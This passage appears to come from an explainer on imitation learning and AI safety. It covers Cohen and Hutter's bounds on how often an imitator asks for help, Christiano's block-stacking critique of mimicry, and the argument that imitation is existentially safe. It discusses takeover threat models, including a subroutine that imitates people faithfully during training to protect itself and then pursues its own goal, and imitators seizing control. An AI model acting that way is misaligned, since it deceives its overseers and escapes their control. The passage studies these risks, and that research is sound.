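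This addresses the imitator's uncertainty but not the person's own mistakes. If someone presses the wrong button once in 1,000 times, then even with a perfect model of them, an agent can press it deliberately and add only about 6.9 nats (ln 1,000) to its KL divergence from the model.

It is harder to guarantee how often the imitator asks. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda prove that the cubes of its asking probabilities have a finite expected sum, so asking becomes rarer. The theorem would still permit a probability of $1/\sqrt t$ at step $t$, or about 2,000 questions in the first million steps. They also simulated an assistant that learned to choose restaurants for a travel agency's three fussy clients, starting from about half a million candidate models. It asked about 487 times in 32,768 steps, and no client left in any of 20 runs. If all the models started with equal weight, the theorem's limit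 on the sum of cubes for this problem is about $2\times10^{50}$, so the evidence of infrequent asking comes from the simulation.

The guarantee also requires the true model of the human to be among the candidates, which is unrealistic. Choosing $\alpha$ well requires an estimate of that model's prior weight. No one yet knows how to approximate the method for large language models. An ensemble of networks might help, but Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to endorse one where catastrophe is possible, unless there is a strong argument that it covers all the relevant hypotheses.

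### Imitators less able than the person

Paul Christiano raises a different problem in *Against mimicry*, an essay on the website Arbital. In his example, a person stacks blocks in three seconds, and the pile collapses 5% of the time. A robot needs ten seconds to stack the blocks, but it can drop them just as the person does. Christiano argues that, under many natural definitions of imitation, the robot imitates the person best by failing every time.

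He doesn't specify the direction of the KL divergence. The table gives four divergences between the person's behaviour and each of three things the robot could do, with Jensen–Shannon scaled so that its maximum is 1.39.

| Robot's behaviour | Forward KL | Reverse KL | Jensen–Shannon | Total variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always fails | infinite | 3.0 | 1.19 | 0.95 |
| Stacks slowly 95% of the time, otherwise fails | infinite | infinite | 1.32 | 0.95 |
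| Always stacks slowly | infinite | infinite | 1.39 | 1 |

Reverse KL rules out every option except failure, because the person never stacks slowly. Jensen–Shannon divergence also favours failure, and total variation distance is the same for the first two rows. The robot never reproduces the person's fast successes, so forward KL is infinite for every option and can't rank them.

Forward KL does rank the robot's options if the robot can attempt the fast method and succeeds 1% of the time. The divergence is 4.2 nats if the robot always uses the fast method, and higher if it ever stacks slowly. Minimising the divergence therefore makes the robot drop the blocks 99% of the time, because only fast attempts can match the person's usual success. The headline model fails in the same way when it adds weekdays it has no information about.

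A distance that treats similar outcomes as close would avoid this. Suppose that replacing a fast success with a slow one counts as an error of 1, and replacing a success with a collapse, or the reverse, counts as 10. The smallest average error is then 9.5 if the robot always fails and 0.95 if it stacks slowly 95% of the time. But to choose those numbers, someone has to say what matters about the task, which is difficult for written answers.

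An imitation penalty has the same fault when it is used to restrain an agent. In the example, dropping the blocks incurs a penalty of 3.0 nats, and stacking them slowly is forbidden. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) reports a milder case from reinforcement learning experiments, where a stronger KL penalty lowered accuracy from 0.978 to 0.821. The penalty keeps a policy close to the base model's mix of behaviour, which helps only if that mix is better than what training would otherwise reach.

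Christiano's remedy in *Mimicry and meeting halfway* is for the person to change the demonstration. An evaluator tries to tell the person's attempts from the robot's, much like the discriminator in GAIL. The person and the robot each try to be mistaken for the other, but the person must always complete the task. The person would soon start stacking slowly enough for the robot to copy. A demonstration within the robot's abilities removes the misspecification, so the choice of divergence matters much less.

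In *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry*, Christiano gives the example of a video game in which the human player sometimes collects a star that the program can't learn to reach. The evaluator may learn that whoever collects a star is human, and the program then wastes its effort on stars when it could be scoring points. Under his scheme, the human player notices that the evaluator is using this rule and stops collecting stars.

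The scheme works only if the person and the robot can do the task in the same way. If the person can only walk and the robot can only crawl, they have no common way to move. The evaluator must also be able to tell success from failure, stay roughly as capable as the robot, and be understandable enough for the person to adapt to it. Christiano thinks researchers already do something similar when they choose tasks and methods that their systems can imitate.

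### The case that imitation alone is safe

Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, defend imitators that have no reward to maximise. They argue that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, and that very few would accept human extinction if they did. An advanced system that did both would be a very poor imitation of a person, even though it was trained to be indistinguishable from one.

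A critic can reply that nobody has had the opportunity, so the records don't show what people would do with that much power. The point about extinction partly answers this, but it is less reassuring about an imitator that takes control and lets people live. Christiano expects that machines will be unable to match people in some domains, which also weakens the premise that advanced imitators will imitate well, though an imitator that drops blocks is very different from one that seizes power.

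Most of the paper answers six arguments that imitation could be catastrophic, several of which involve a goal-directed subroutine taking over the imitator. In one, the subroutine could predict people accurately during training to protect itself and pursue its own goal later. Cohen and Hutter reply that a part of the network that only approves another part's predictions does nothing useful, so training would tend to replace it with a constant. They trust this reply less than their others because it depends on the network's architecture.

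Another of the six comes from David Krueger's *Imitation learning considered unsafe?* (2019), which argues that a flexible imitator will probably learn to plan. In Cohen and Hutter's version of the argument, "achieve this goal optimally" is often simpler than "achieve it as a human would", so the imitator may learn to act optimally instead. They answer that, to model the whole data set, such an imitator would have to predict human behaviour in most contexts and optimal behaviour in a few, which is a complicated way to explain data that humans produced.

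The 2024 argument relies on such cumbersome models, which imitate the person until an event occurs and then seek reward. Hutter and Michael Cohen worked on both papers, and the two are compatible because the theorem holds even if these models have only a tiny share of the imitator's weight. Suppose the share is two in a billion. The imitator on its own would almost certainly never follow these models in a thousand new situations, while an agent with a budget of 20 nats could follow them every time. The imitator's safety still depends on the number of situations, since in a billion independent ones it would follow these models about twice.

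Cohen and Hutter draw the same distinction when they advise regulators to restrict agents that plan over the long term to maximise reward, but not to restrict imitators in the same way. Their defence of imitators could cover a language model fine-tuned only on human answers, but not one that developers then trained as a long-term planner.
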